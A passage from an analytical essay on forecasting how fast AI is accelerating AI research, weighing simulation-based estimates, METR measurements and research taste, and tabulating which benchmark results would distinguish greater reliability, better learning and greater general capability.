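| Keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

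The methods are not independent, because several rely on the same evidence from Anthropic. The earliest date is also the least secure. It comes from keeping only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November. So few simulations met this condition that the model's structure may be wrong, and those few may then be poor guides. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May made the predicted arrival later. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for their forecasting error but reached no strong conclusion.

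None of the methods separates reliability from ability, though the forecast depends heavily on the difference. METR measured faster progress on well-specified tasks. If that progress came mostly from agents making fewer mistakes in work people had already planned, experiments would run faster and need less supervision. But people would still choose the experiments, and human judgement would increasingly limit the pace of research. Supervision could also fall by less than it seems, because METR warns that an AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more work.

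The speed-up is more likely to compound if models are also getting better at choosing what to study, which the AI Futures Project calls research taste. In the median simulation that matches the 1.7-fold speed-up, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. But Newsroom America reported that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. That result counts against the simulation but doesn't refute it, because it covers public models and only one kind of research design.

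In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That condition depends on gains on well-specified work spreading to the rest of research.

### What each explanation predicts

To test that assumption, a forecaster needs results that would differ depending on which explanation is right. The table compares a new model with its predecessor, using the same harness and compute limits. The pass@k comparison uses many attempts at short tasks that can't be solved by guessing. The tasks are short because greater reliability can also raise pass@k on long ones.

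The predictions for better learning assume that the developer trained both models on the same data. If the developer instead used a more efficient learner to reach the old model's level with less data, none of these scores would change. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration in programming and mathematics, so the unfamiliar tasks should come from other fields.

| Measure | More reliability | Better learning from data | Greater general capability | Shared predictions |
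|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k | Little change, or a fall | Rises in fields covered by the training data | Rises across many fields | Better learning and general capability both predict a rise |
| pass^k | Rises, mainly on tasks the old model sometimes solved | Rises as the model masters more of its training material | Rises across many fields if the model solves new tasks dependably | All three predict a rise |
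| 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon | Rises if slips disappear mainly on short tasks; otherwise may not change | No definite prediction | Falls if new successes are mainly on long tasks; otherwise may not change | A steady ratio fits all three |
| Performance without written reasoning | Little change on single-step questions | Rises in fields covered by the training data | Rises across many fields | Better learning and general capability both predict a rise |
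| Unfamiliar tasks | Fewer slips on kinds of task the old model sometimes solved; continued failure on the rest | Fewer examples or moves needed, if the gain extends to learning after training | Success on kinds of task the old model always failed | Better learning and general capability can both produce new successes |
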